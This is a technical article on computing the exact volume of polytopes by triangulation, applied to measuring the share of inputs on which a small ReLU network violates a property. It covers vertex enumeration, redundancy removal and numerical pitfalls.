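# Computing the exact volume of a polytope by triangulation and signed decomposition

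## What polytope volume is and why neural network verifiers compute it

A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, such as a convex polygon in the plane, a cube or pyramid in space, or a similar body in higher dimensions. Its volume is its length on a line, its area in the plane, and the corresponding measure of size in higher dimensions. People usually compute it to find a proportion. If every point of a region is equally likely, the probability of an event is the volume of the part where the event happens, divided by the volume of the whole. Researchers in social choice use this to find how often a voting rule produces a paradox. The dimension of their polytopes grows quickly with the number of candidates, reaching 119 for five. *Polytope volume in Normaliz* (Bruns, 2021) reports handling polytopes of that dimension with Normaliz, a program for computations on polytopes and cones.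 Researchers who verify neural networks similarly want to know the share of inputs on which a network behaves incorrectly.

### Two ways to write a polytope down

Every polytope has both an H-representation and a V-representation, by the Minkowski–Weyl theorem. The H-representation is a list of linear inequalities, written together as $Ax \le b$, each of which keeps the points on one side of a hyperplane. The V-representation is a list of corners, or vertices. The polytope is their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. In the plane, this is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around nails in a board. *Frequently Asked Questions in Polyhedral Computation* (Fukuda, 2022) gives the theorem and most of the definitions below. Below, $d$ is the dimension, $m$ the number of facets (or inequalities) and $n$ the number of vertices.

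A facet is a side of dimension $d-1$, such as an edge of a polygon or one of the six squares of a cube. A face is a side of any dimension, so the cube's edges and corners are also faces. A simplex is the convex hull of $d+1$ points that don't all lie in one hyperplane. It is a triangle in the plane and a tetrahedron in space.

A polytope is simple if exactly $d$ facets meet at every vertex, and simplicial if every facet is a simplex. The cube is simple, since three squares meet at each corner, but squares aren't triangles, so it is not simplicial. With the octahedron it is the other way round: all eight sides are triangles, and four of them meet at each vertex. A pyramid on a square base is neither, because of the four triangles at its tip and the square underneath. (In the plane the distinction disappears. Every polygon is both.)

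The two descriptions can differ enormously in length. A $d$-dimensional cube needs only $2d$ inequalities but has $2^d$ vertices. Conversely, the cross-polytope, the $d$-dimensional analogue of the octahedron, has $2d$ vertices and $2^d$ facets, as *An FPTAS for the Volume of a V-polytope* (2016) notes. In dimension 20, these numbers are 40 and 1,048,576. The starting description therefore matters a great deal, and computing the vertices from the inequalities, a task called vertex enumeration, can itself require a lot of computation.

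### The volume of a simplex

The simplex is the one shape for which the volume is easy in every dimension. If its vertices are $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_d$, then

$$\mathrm{vol} = \frac{|\det(v_1 - v_0,\ \dots,\ v_d - v_0)|}{d!}.$$

The determinant gives the volume of the parallelotope (a slanted box) whose edges are the vectors $v_i - v_0$. The simplex fills $1/d!$ of that volume, as *Volume of Hypercubes Clipped by Hyperplanes and Combinatorial Identities* (2015) notes in a short review of exact methods.

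The $d!$ comes from dividing the unit cube into simplices according to the order of each point's coordinates. The points with $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_d$ form one simplex, and each of the other orders gives another, for a total of $d!$. Reordering the coordinates maps any of these simplices onto any other, so they all have the same volume, $1/d!$. Each has an edge determinant of $\pm 1$. Any other simplex is the image of one of them under an affine map (a linear map plus a shift), which multiplies the volume and the absolute value of the edge determinant by the same factor. The volume of any simplex is therefore the absolute value of its edge determinant divided by $d!$.

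As a check, take the triangle with vertices $(1/2, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(3/4, 1/4)$. The edge vectors from the first vertex are $(1/2, 0)$ and $(1/4, 1/4)$. Their determinant is $1/8$, and dividing by $2!$ gives an area of $1/16$. Half the base times the height gives the same area, since the base is $1/2$ and the height is $1/4$.

The three coordinate planes cut the octahedron with vertices at distance 1 from the origin along each axis into eight tetrahedra. Each tetrahedron has determinant 1 and hence volume $1/6$, so the octahedron's volume is $8/6 = 4/3$. The computer algebra system Macaulay2, which triangulates a polytope before computing its volume, returns exactly this fraction. Any full-dimensional polytope whose vertices have rational coordinates also has rational volume, since the formula uses only addition, multiplication and division by $d!$.

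### Linear regions of a ReLU network

A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron is on in the first case and off in the second. Once we fix which neurons are on, the whole network computes a single affine function. The set of inputs that produce a given on/off pattern is called a linear region.

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) gives the inequalities and the affine function for each region in matrix form. With one hidden layer, each neuron contributes one inequality. Its weighted sum is at least zero if the neuron is on and at most zero if it is off. The affine function comes from setting the weights of the off neurons to zero and multiplying the layers together. In a deeper network, the second layer receives only the output of the first,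 which is affine within each first-layer region. Each second-layer neuron therefore adds a linear inequality whose coefficients depend on the first-layer region. The same reasoning applies to each later layer.

A network usually has far fewer regions than on/off patterns. One network trained by Xu and colleagues has two inputs and 20 hidden neurons, which allows over a million patterns, but it has only 91 regions in the square they looked at. Each remaining pattern requires inequalities that no input in the square can satisfy together. Another of their networks, with layers of 10 and 5 neurons, has 41 regions.

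For volume purposes, the useful fact is how little one has to store. An algorithm in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) keeps two things for each region $r$: the affine function $A_r x + a_r$ that equals the network there, and the inequalities $C_r x + c_r \ge 0$ that mark the region out. Suppose now that an output $f(x)$ counts as a violation when $g^T f(x) \ge t$, for some fixed vector $g$ and number $t$. Inside region $r$ this condition becomes

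$$g^T A_r\, x \ \ge\ t - g^T a_r,$$

which is one more linear inequality in $x$. Append it to the region's own inequalities and to the limits on the input, and the result is a bounded set with finitely many linear inequalities. In other words, the violating inputs inside one region form a polytope, and we already have its H-representation. (A property made of several inequalities can fail in several ways. Its violating set in a region is then a union of such polytopes, possibly overlapping.)

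### A small network with violating area 5/16

This example network is small enough to work through by hand. It takes a point $(x, y)$ in the unit square as input and outputs the sum of two hidden neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$. The output should stay below $1/2$, so an input is a violation when the output is at least $1/2$.

The neurons switch on and off at the lines $x+y=1$ and $x=y$. These lines are the diagonals of the square and cut it into four triangles of area $1/4$, one for each on/off pattern.

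| $x+y-1$ | $x-y$ | Region of the square | Output there | Violating piece | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | left triangle | $0$ | none | 0 |
| on | off | top triangle | $x+y-1$ | triangle $(1/2,1)$, $(3/4,3/4)$, $(1,1)$ | 1/16 |
| off | on | bottom triangle | $x-y$ | triangle $(1/2,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(3/4,1/4)$ | 1/16 |
| on | on | right triangle | $2x-1$ | quadrilateral $(3/4,1/4)$, $(3/4,3/4)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ | 3/16 |

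The violating piece at the bottom is the triangle from the check of the simplex formula, and the one at the top is its mirror image. On the right, where both neurons are on, $y$ drops out of the sum, so the condition becomes $x \ge 3/4$. This leaves a quadrilateral with two vertical sides, of lengths $1/2$ and $1$, a distance $1/4$ apart. Its area is the average of the two lengths times the distance, $3/4 \cdot 1/4 = 3/16$. We call this piece *the trapezoid*. It is the only one of the three that isn't already a simplex, so it is the only one where the choice of volume algorithm matters.

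The regions meet only along line segments, which have no area, so their total area is $1/16 + 1/16 + 3/16 = 5/16$. The square has area 1, so the violating share of the inputs is also 5/16, or 31.25%.

### Why a verifier would want this number

Ordinary verification determines only whether any allowed input violates the property. The small network violates it, because the input $(1, 0)$ gives an output of 1. The result would be the same if the violating inputs filled a sliver in one corner of the square instead of almost a third of it, and for many purposes that difference matters.

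*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) and *PREMAP* (2024) address the graded question. Both use a quantitative property $(I, O, p)$, where $I$ is a set of inputs, $O$ is a set of acceptable outputs and $p$ is a proportion. The property holds if the inputs in $I$ with outputs in $O$ make up at least a proportion $p$ of the volume of $I$. In the small network this proportion is $11/16 = 0.6875$, so the property holds for $p = 0.68$ and fails for $p = 0.69$.

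The procedure in these two papers builds non-overlapping polytopes inside the set of acceptable inputs and adds up their volumes. It returns "true" only once the exact total reaches $p$ times the volume of $I$. A "true" is correct because the total cannot exceed the volume of the acceptable set. If the total is too small, the procedure can take a neuron whose state is undecided and handle its on and off cases separately, which replaces one polytope with two whose combined volume is at least as large. When no undecided neurons are left, the polytopes fill the acceptable set, so a "false" is also correct.

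While shaping its polytopes, the procedure optimises a sampled and smoothed estimate of the volume. A poor estimate at this stage leads to looser polytopes and more splitting. An error in the final total is more serious because the soundness of the verdict depends on it. An overestimate could cause the verifier to report that a property has been proved when it actually fails.

### What "exact" can mean

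The word "exact" covers three separate guarantees here, and a program may offer one without the others.

One is an *exact formula*, with no sampling error. Adding up the volumes of simplices, with or without signs, involves no randomness. If we instead sample 10,000 random points from the unit square, the fraction that violates the property will be near $5/16$, with a standard error of about 0.005, which is too large to distinguish $p = 0.687$ from $p = 0.688$. Much more sophisticated random methods keep working in high dimension. The entry *Volume* in an online list of algorithmic problems on polytopes describes their guarantee: a result within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of the true volume, with probability at least $3/4$, in time polynomial in the input size and $1/\varepsilon$.

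Another sense is *exact arithmetic*, which concerns how the computer handles numbers. A program that works with whole numbers and fractions of unlimited length never rounds. Most programs instead use floating-point numbers, which keep about sixteen digits, and rounding can then make an exact formula give a very wrong answer. Bruns gives an example in which vinci, a floating-point program for polytope volumes, ran two algorithms on a polytope that compares four voting schemes. Both algorithms use formulas that are exact in the first sense. One correctly found a volume of about $1.26 \cdot 10^{-25}$. The other, which adds and subtracts simplices, gave $9.29 \cdot 10^{-8}$, too large by a factor of about $7 \cdot 10^{17}$.

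A result with a *proved error bound* lies between these. Normaliz normally works with fractions, but in extreme cases the fractions become too long to add. The user can then have it compute each simplex volume exactly and truncate it to a multiple of $10^{-100}$ before adding. The total error is at most the number of simplices times $10^{-100}$. The largest computation that Bruns lists has about 39 billion simplices, so at this setting the error would be below $4 \cdot 10^{-90}$. For a verifier, this is as good as a fraction unless the threshold lies within the error bound of the computed volume. For example, deciding whether the small network is acceptable on at least $11/16$ of its inputs requires the exact fraction.

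### How hard the problem is

Computing a polytope's volume is easy in two dimensions and gets hard as the dimension grows. Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, proved that finding the volume from the facets alone, or from the vertices alone, is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix. (The permanent is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus signs, and it is far harder to compute.) The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in the class #P. These problems involve counting solutions that are each easy to check, such as the ways to satisfy a logical formula. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-hard problem.

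We can see one reason for this from the simplices in the derivation of $d!$, following an argument that Gritzmann and Klee summarise in *Computational Convexity*. Suppose we have $d$ tasks, and some must come before others. Take the points of the unit cube that satisfy $x_i \le x_j$ whenever task $i$ must come before task $j$. They form a polytope made up of the simplices, out of the $d!$, whose order is a permissible schedule. Its volume times $d!$ is therefore the number of permissible schedules, and Brightwell and Winkler showed that counting these is as hard as any problem in #P. The inequalities contain no coefficients other than 0, 1 and −1, so the difficulty does not come from large numbers in the input.

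Another obstacle for polytopes in H-representation is the length of the answer. *Polytope Volume Computation* (Lawrence, 1989) constructs a family of these polytopes for which the number of digits in the volume's denominator grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the input, so no algorithm can write down the exact fraction in polynomial time.

When the dimension is fixed, however, computing the volume from either description takes only polynomial time. Gritzmann and Klee also list two tractable cases in which the dimension may grow: simple or nearly simple polytopes given by their vertices, and simplicial or nearly simplicial polytopes given by their inequalities.

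The hardness proofs reveal little about how hard the problem is when both descriptions are given, because their polytopes tend to have one short description and one exponentially long one. A standard hard example is a cube with a single flat cut through it. If the cut misses the cube's corners, the result is a simple polytope, so adding the list of vertices to the input would make this one of the tractable cases. "Polynomial time" would then allow a very long computation, since it is measured against an input that includes the very long vertex list. The December 2016 version of Gritzmann and Klee's chapter does not settle how hard the problem is with both descriptions given, and we know of no later result that does. If there is a hard family, its polytopes must get further and further from being simple and from being simplicial as the dimension grows.

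## Preparing a region: inequalities, vertices and facets

A volume algorithm needs a complete description of a polytope, preferably with nothing redundant. The inequalities from a neural network usually include many that repeat one another or have no effect, and some on/off patterns describe a region with no inputs or no area. Most of the cleanup relies on linear programming (LP), which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. LP takes little computation compared with the conversions described below. Fukuda calls an LP with 100 variables and 100,000 inequalities very easy for a standard workstation, but considers finding the vertices of a polytope of that size intractable.

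### From an on/off pattern to inequalities

Pick an input and run the network on it. This shows which neurons are on, and we can then work out the inequalities of the surrounding region one layer at a time. Let $W^l$ and $b^l$ be the weights and constants of layer $l$, and let $D^l$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Inside the region, the weighted sums in layer $l$ equal $\hat W^l x + \hat b^l$, where

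$$\hat W^1 = W^1,\quad \hat b^1 = b^1,\qquad \hat W^{l+1} = W^{l+1} D^l\, \hat W^l,\quad \hat b^{l+1} = W^{l+1} D^l\, \hat b^l + b^{l+1}.$$

This is the recursion of Xu and colleagues in slightly different notation. As with a single layer, each row of $\hat W^l x + \hat b^l$ gives an inequality whose direction depends on whether the neuron is on or off. A neuron is on only if its sum is positive, which makes the inequality for an active neuron strict. But a neuron whose sum is zero outputs zero whether we count it as on or off, so Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, use a non-strict inequality instead.

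This gives one inequality per hidden neuron, regardless of the network's depth. The input box adds $2d$ more, and the violated property adds at least one. For a classifier with $K$ classes, *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) uses $K-1$ inequalities to state that a particular class scores higher than each of the others.

Most redundant inequalities come from later layers. Suppose we add a second layer to the small network, with a single neuron that receives the first hidden output minus the second. In the right triangle, where both first-layer neurons are on, its weighted sum is $(x+y-1)-(x-y) = 2y-1$, so it cuts the triangle in two at $y = 1/2$. In the top triangle its sum is $x+y-1$, which is already required to be non-negative there, so the new inequality is a copy of an old one. The bottom triangle also gets a copy. In the left triangle the neuron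 receives only zeros, so its inequality is $0 \le 0$.

We must check for rows of zeros before any step that divides by the length of a row. If the inequality for such a row is true, we delete the row. If it is false, such as $0 \le -1$, the region is empty.

### Empty, flat or full-dimensional

The same extended network also has a flat region. With the new neuron off in the top triangle, the inequalities include both $x+y \ge 1$ and $x+y \le 1$, so the region is only the segment from $(0,1)$ to $(1/2,1/2)$.

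A single LP detects both flat and empty regions. Write the inequalities as $a_i \cdot x \le b_i$ and solve

$$\max\ r \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i \cdot x + \lVert a_i \rVert\, r \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

For positive $r$, each constraint requires $x$ to be on the correct side of a hyperplane and at least $r$ away from it, so the solution gives the centre and radius of the largest ball that fits in the region. If the optimal $r$ is positive, the region has volume and $x$ is an interior point, which some later steps need. If the optimal $r$ is zero, the region is flat, and if it is negative, the region is empty.

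In the trapezoid, the sides $x = 3/4$ and $x = 1$ are $1/4$ apart, so $r$ can be at most $1/8$. The point $(7/8, 1/2)$ achieves this. (So do other points on the same vertical line, since the ball has room to slide up and down.)

The lengths $\lVert a_i \rVert$ cause trouble in exact arithmetic because they can be irrational. For the trapezoid's two diagonal sides, both coefficients in the inequality are $\pm 1$, so $\lVert a_i \rVert = \sqrt 2$. Avis and Jordan (2024), in *Parallel Redundancy Removal in lrslib with Application to Projections*, leave the lengths out. The optimum then no longer describes the largest ball, but it is positive in the same cases, and when it is, the solution still gives an interior point.

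With floating-point numbers, an LP solver can't reliably distinguish $r = 0$ from $r = 10^{-12}$, so it may discard a very thin region as flat. In the plane, we can bound the area lost. A convex region whose largest inscribed circle has radius $r$ fits into a strip of width $3r$, and such a strip covers an area of less than $4.3r$ in the unit square. Discarding a region with $r = 10^{-9}$ therefore loses an area of less than $5 \cdot 10^{-9}$. This is negligible for one region, but perhaps not for a network with a million thin regions.

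This LP is worth running even if the next program has its own checks. Qhull, a widely used floating-point program for convex hulls, stops with a message if it cannot build a first simplex from its input points. According to its manual, the points are then usually degenerate and the user should remove a dimension. That would give the wrong volume, because dropping a coordinate of the flat segment above leaves an interval of length $1/2$, whereas the area we want is 0. The volume computation should instead record 0 and go on to the next region.

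### Removing redundant inequalities

An inequality is redundant if deleting it leaves the polytope unchanged. To test $s \cdot x \le t$, Fukuda maximises $s \cdot x$ subject to all the other inequalities and the relaxed version $s \cdot x \le t+1$, which keeps the maximum finite. If the maximum is at most $t$, the other inequalities imply this one. For an inequality with $\ge$, we minimise instead.

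The trapezoid starts with seven inequalities. The third column of the table gives the test result for each one when the other six are kept.

| Inequality | Where it comes from | Extreme value when relaxed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x+y \ge 1$ | first neuron on | $3/4$ | needed |
| $x-y \ge 0$ | second neuron on | $-1/4$ | needed |
| $x \ge 3/4$ | violated property | $1/2$ | needed |
| $x \le 1$ | box | $2$ | needed |
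| $x \ge 0$ | box | $3/4$ | redundant |
| $y \ge 0$ | box | $0$ | redundant |
| $y \le 1$ | box | $1$ | redundant |

We can drop $y \le 1$ because it follows from $y \le x$ and $x \le 1$. The line $y=1$ still touches the trapezoid at the corner $(1,1)$, and Avis and Jordan call such an inequality weakly redundant. The inequality $x \ge 0$ is strongly redundant because the line $x=0$ does not touch the trapezoid.

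Testing all inequalities separately, perhaps on several processors, can remove too many weakly redundant ones. If the list contained both $x \le 1$ and $2x \le 2$, each would be redundant because of the other, so the program would delete both and leave the trapezoid open on the right. Avis and Jordan prevent this by dividing each row by the greatest common divisor of its entries and sorting the rows, which brings identical ones together. This is enough for a full-dimensional region, but in a flat one, different rows can still be interchangeable, which is another reason to run the LP for flatness first.

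Testing every inequality takes $m$ LPs. A shortcut is to find the smallest box around the region, using $2d$ LPs, and discard every inequality that holds strictly on the whole box. The inequality must hold strictly because $x \le 1$ holds on the whole box around the trapezoid, and we need it. Vincent and Schwager found that this kind of check can identify as many as 90% of the redundant inequalities.

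Clarkson's algorithm still solves $m$ LPs but keeps them small. It maintains a list of inequalities already known to be needed and tests each new one only against that list. If the list implies the new inequality, it is redundant. Otherwise the LP returns a point that satisfies the list but breaks the new inequality. The algorithm then moves from an interior point of the polytope towards that point, and the first inequality it hits goes on the list. (If it hits several at once, it needs an extra step to choose a correct one.)

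Clarkson's algorithm saves the most time when many of the inequalities are redundant. Avis and Jordan timed it on 40,000 inequalities in dimension 6, of which only 261 were needed. It took 83 seconds, and the standard method took 2,814. On another input, with 3,447 inequalities of which all but three were needed, the times were 165 and 203 seconds. Regions of a large network with few inputs should resemble the first case, since most neurons switch away from the region's boundary.

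### Three ways to find the vertices

Some volume algorithms work from the inequalities alone, but many also need the vertices. The programs cdd, lrs and Qhull find them in quite different ways.

cdd and its library version cddlib use the double description method, which adds the inequalities one at a time and keeps the vertex list up to date. For the trapezoid, we can start with $x+y \ge 1$, $x \ge y$ and $x \le 1$. They enclose a triangle with vertices $(1/2,1/2)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Now we add $x \ge 3/4$. This cuts off $(1/2,1/2)$, and the new vertices appear where the line $x = 3/4$ crosses an edge between a vertex that stays and one that goes. There are two such edges, and they give $(3/4,1/4)$ and $(3/4,3/4)$. Together with $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, these are the four vertices of the trapezoid. In higher dimensions the program has to work out which pairs of vertices share an edge, and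 an intermediate polytope can have far more vertices than the final one.

lrs uses reverse search, which runs the simplex method for LP backwards. The simplex method walks along edges from vertex to vertex, always improving some objective, until it reaches the best vertex. With a fixed rule for choosing the next step, the routes from all the vertices form a tree with the best vertex at its root. Let the objective be $x+2y$ and let the rule be to move to the neighbour with the highest value. The root is then $(1,1)$. The vertices $(1,0)$ and $(3/4,3/4)$ lead directly to it, and $(3/4,1/4)$ leads to $(3/4,3/4)$. Reverse search starts at the root, looks at each neighbour and goes there only if the rule would lead straight back. From $(1,0)$ it doesn't continue to $(3/4,1/4)$, since the route from there goes the other way. It therefore reaches every vertex without having to store the ones it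 has already found. (The rule in lrs itself is different, but the principle is the same.)

lrs works with bases, which are sets of $d$ inequalities whose hyperplanes meet in a single vertex. If we had left $y \ge 0$ in the list, three lines would pass through $(1,0)$, and any two of them would form a basis. lrs could then visit this vertex up to three times. As *lrsarith* (2021) explains, lrs prints the vertex only for the lexicographically smallest basis, so the output has no duplicates, but the extra visits take time. This is one reason redundant inequalities can greatly slow down the search for vertices, a problem that *New computer-based search strategies for extreme functions* (2015) also points out.

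Qhull computes convex hulls, so it first turns the inequalities into points. It moves the interior point to the origin, which gives every inequality the form $a \cdot x \le b$ with $b > 0$, and then replaces each inequality with the point $a/b$. The convex hull of these points is the polar dual, and each of its facets corresponds to a vertex of the original polytope. With $(7/8,1/2)$ as the interior point, the four needed inequalities of the trapezoid become $(8,0)$, $(-8,0)$, $(-8/3,8/3)$ and $(-8/3,-8/3)$. The edge from $(8,0)$ to $(-8/3,8/3)$ lies on the line $p/8 + q/2 = 1$. Adding the line's coefficients, $(1/8,1/2)$, to the interior point gives the vertex $(1,1)$.

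The redundant inequality $x \ge 0$ becomes the dual point $(-8/7,0)$, which is inside the hull, and the redundant inequality $y \le 1$ becomes $(0,2)$, which is on the edge we just used. The Qhull manual specifies a point "clearly inside" the region because an inequality at distance $\delta$ from the interior point becomes a dual point at distance $1/\delta$ from the origin. An interior point too close to the boundary therefore produces very large coordinates and a loss of precision.

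Fukuda recommends cdd for highly degenerate polytopes, where many hyperplanes meet at the same vertex, and lrs and Qhull for the rest. For one 6-dimensional polytope with 3,551 facets and 303,965 vertices, Avis and Jordan report that lrs found the vertices in about a minute, while the cddlib program took 14 hours.

### What conversion costs

In 1997 Büeler, Enge and Fukuda timed the conversions in both directions as part of a comparison of volume algorithms. Enge (2020), in *[Re] Volume computation for polytopes*, repeated the measurements with essentially the same software on a laptop. Some of the results, in seconds:

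| Polytope | $d$ | Facets | Vertices | H→V | V→H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cube-10 | 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 0.023 | 0.26 |
| cube-14 | 14 | 28 | 16,384 | 0.56 | 63 |
| rh-10-25 (random inequalities) | 10 | 25 | 7,724 | 3.7 | 530 |
| CC8(11) | 8 | 88 | 121 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| rv-8-30 (random vertices) | 8 | 4,482 | 30 | 110 | 1.6 |

Going from the short description to the long one is the easy direction, even though the output is much larger. Each vertex of the 14-dimensional cube, for example, lies on exactly 14 of its 28 facets, so it has only one basis, and lrs visits it once. In the opposite direction, the input is 16,384 vertices, and each facet contains 8,192 of them. A vast number of different sets of 14 vertices determine the same facet, and a program has to avoid finding that facet repeatedly. Enge used lrs for the easy direction and another program, pd, for the hard one.

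For rh-10-25, the conversion from inequalities took 3.7 seconds and the fastest volume algorithm then took 0.15 seconds, so preparation accounted for nearly all the time. Preparation from the vertices would have taken almost nine minutes. In 1997 it took 44,000 seconds, or about 12 hours.

A verifier starts from inequalities. For a region of a ReLU network, finding the vertices from these is usually easier than the reverse, because no more than $d$ of the needed hyperplanes pass through one vertex unless the weights are special. The time per vertex is then modest, but there can be many vertices. With 30 inputs, a region that fills the whole input box has over a billion. Parallel computing helps up to a point. Avis and Jordan (2015) found in *mplrs* that a parallel version of lrs had a clear advantage on most of their problems, even with 8 processor cores.

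### Errors that change the volume

It is easy to forget the input box. Without it, the trapezoid's inequalities are $x+y \ge 1$, $x \ge y$ and $x \ge 3/4$, and the region is unbounded to the right. It has two vertices, $(3/4,1/4)$ and $(3/4,3/4)$, and two rays with directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. cdd marks a vertex with a 1 in the first column of its output and a ray with a 0. A script that ignores this column would read the rays as points and compute an area of $5/16$ for the trapezoid instead of $3/16$. By coincidence, $5/16$ is the correct total for the whole network, so the error could easily go unnoticed. Qhull instead prints a point "at infinity" with all coordinates equal to $-10.101$. Treating this point as a vertex gives an area of about 2.71, more than twice the area of the square.

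Another mistake is to mix up the programs' input formats. cdd and lrs take inequalities as $b + a \cdot x \ge 0$ with the constant first, while Qhull takes them as $a \cdot x + b \le 0$ with the constant last. In the plane, the inequality $x \le 1$ is therefore the row $1, -1, 0$ for cdd and $1, 0, -1$ for Qhull.

Qhull can list the same vertex more than once when its triangulated output option is on. Its manual gives the example of a three-dimensional polytope with 24 facets and 14 vertices, where four facets meet at six of the vertices and six facets meet at the other eight. With the option on, Qhull prints each of those six vertices twice and each of the other eight four times, for a total of 44 points. An alternative option slightly perturbs the input, which makes the copies harder to remove because they are no longer exactly identical. Duplicates do no harm if the next step takes a convex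 hull, but a formula that adds up one term per vertex would count some terms several times.

Nearly parallel inequalities make the position of a vertex uncertain. The lines $x = 1$ and $x + \varepsilon y = 1 + \varepsilon/2$ meet at $(1, 1/2)$. But when $\varepsilon = 10^{-15}$, standard floating-point arithmetic rounds $1 + \varepsilon/2$ enough to move the computed intersection to $y \approx 0.444$. The area barely changes because the two lines are so close together. The larger risk is that a program matches vertices to lines inconsistently and loses a vertex.

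A lost vertex always makes the convex hull smaller. Without $(1,1)$, the trapezoid becomes a triangle of area $1/16$, and the network's violating share falls from $5/16$ to $3/16$. A verifier that measures violations would then overstate the network's safety, while one that measures acceptable inputs understates it when a vertex is lost. Losing an inequality can only make the region larger, so it has the opposite effect in each case.

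## Summing simplices: volume by triangulation

Once we have a polytope's vertices and facets, the most direct way to find its volume is to divide it into simplices and add up their volumes. The diagonal from $(3/4,1/4)$ to $(1,1)$ divides the trapezoid into two triangles of height $1/4$. One has a base of length $1$ on the side $x=1$, and the other has a base of length $1/2$ on the side $x=3/4$. Their areas are $1/8$ and $1/16$, so the trapezoid has area $3/16$.

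A polygon with $n$ vertices always splits into $n-2$ triangles this way, as Glazyrin notes in *Lower bounds for the simplexity of the n-cube* (2009). In three or more dimensions, the number of simplices depends on where we cut. De Loera's slides *Volumes and Integrals over Polytopes* (2011) show a polyhedron with one triangulation of 6 simplices and another of 8. A single determinant takes only about $d^3$ operations, so the number of simplices usually decides whether the computation is feasible.

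### Joining the boundary to an interior point

Boundary triangulation divides each facet into $(d-1)$-dimensional simplices and joins each one to the same point inside the polytope. Every ray from that point crosses the boundary exactly once, so the resulting simplices fill the polytope without overlapping. The centre of the largest inscribed ball is a convenient choice because the LP that checks for flat regions already computes it.

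For the trapezoid, this centre can be $(7/8,1/2)$, and the facets are the four sides. The triangles over the two vertical sides have areas $1/32$ and $1/16$, and those over the two slanted sides have area $3/64$ each. The areas again sum to $3/16$, but this triangulation uses four triangles instead of two.

The point can also be outside the polytope, as long as we keep track of signs. *Faster Polyhedral Intersections in 3D* (2026) uses the origin for three-dimensional polyhedra, wherever the polyhedron happens to be. The algorithm fans each face into triangles from one of its corners, going round every face in the same direction as seen from outside. It then adds up the signed volumes of the tetrahedra that join these triangles to the origin. In the plane, the same rule goes anticlockwise round the polygon and adds half the determinant of each pair of neighbouring vertices. Starting from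 $(3/4,1/4)$, the trapezoid gives

$$-\tfrac18 + \tfrac12 + 0 - \tfrac{3}{16} = \tfrac{3}{16}.$$

The triangle over the side $x=1$ has area $1/2$ and extends well outside the trapezoid. The two negative terms remove the excess. The zero term comes from the side on the line $y=x$, because that line passes through the origin.

In three dimensions the facets are polygons, which are easy to fan into triangles. In higher dimensions each facet is a polytope that must be triangulated unless it is already a simplex. Boundary triangulation therefore needs one of the methods below to triangulate the non-simplex facets.

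### Adding one vertex at a time

An incremental algorithm builds the polytope from its vertices and triangulates it along the way:

1. Choose $d+1$ vertices that form a simplex. This is the first simplex of the triangulation, and its facets are the facets of the current hull.
2. Take another vertex $p$ and find the facets that are visible from it. A facet is visible if $p$ lies strictly on the outer side of its hyperplane.
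3. Join $p$ to every $(d-1)$-dimensional simplex that the current triangulation has in a visible facet, and add the results to the triangulation.
4. Update the hull. Delete the visible facets, and add a new facet through $p$ and each ridge on the horizon, meaning each $(d-2)$-dimensional face where a visible facet meets one that is not visible. (If $p$ lies exactly in the hyperplane of an old facet, that facet grows to include $p$.)
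5. Repeat from step 2 until no vertices are left.

The new simplices fill exactly the gap between $p$ and the old hull, so they do not overlap with the earlier ones. Suppose we start triangulating the trapezoid with the triangle whose vertices are $(3/4,1/4)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which has area $1/8$. Only the edge between $(3/4,1/4)$ and $(1,1)$ is visible from the remaining vertex, $(3/4,3/4)$. Joining this vertex to that edge adds the triangle of area $1/16$.

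Finding the visible facets can be slow. *The Quickhull Algorithm for Convex Hulls* (Barber, Dobkin and Huhdanpaa, 1996) describes the method that Qhull uses. Each facet has an "outside set" of unprocessed points from which it is visible, and each such point belongs to only one set. The algorithm picks the point in a facet's outside set that is furthest from that facet. Since that facet is visible from the point, the algorithm can find the other visible facets by searching through neighbouring facets, starting there. After adding the new facets, it redistributes the points from the deleted facets' outside sets among the new facets' sets. If no new facet is visible from a point, that point is inside the hull and the algorithm discards it.

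Choosing the furthest point helps Quickhull discard interior points early. For 10,000 random points in a three-dimensional cube, the hull had 125 vertices on average. Quickhull processed 153 points and created 730 facets, while a version that picked points at random processed 387 and created 2,210. But when Barber and colleagues put 300 points on a sphere in five dimensions, making every point a vertex, Quickhull created 28,200 facets and the random version 29,000. A volume computation is closer to the sphere case, since vertex enumeration produces no interior points.

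Quickhull keeps the hull but not the simplices inside it, so to get a volume we can join the final facets to an interior point. Normaliz builds the triangulation using the incremental method above, but it works with cones one dimension higher whose cross-section is the polytope. The result, called the *lexicographic* or *placing* triangulation, depends only on the order of the vertices.

Bruns, Ichim and Söger (2012), in *The power of pyramid decomposition in Normaliz*, describe two problems with large triangulations. Step 3 compares every visible facet with every simplex found so far, which can take an extremely long time. The program also has to store all the simplices, which is difficult at $10^8$ and impossible from about $10^9$.

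Their solution is to postpone step 3. For each visible facet, Normaliz stores only the list of vertices of the pyramid with that facet as its base and $p$ as its apex. It later triangulates each pyramid separately, splitting off smaller pyramids if necessary. If the vertices stay in the same order, the final simplices are exactly those of the lexicographic triangulation. The pyramids are independent, so different processors can work on them at the same time. Because computing the volume requires only a running total, the program can discard each simplex as soon as it has computed the determinant.

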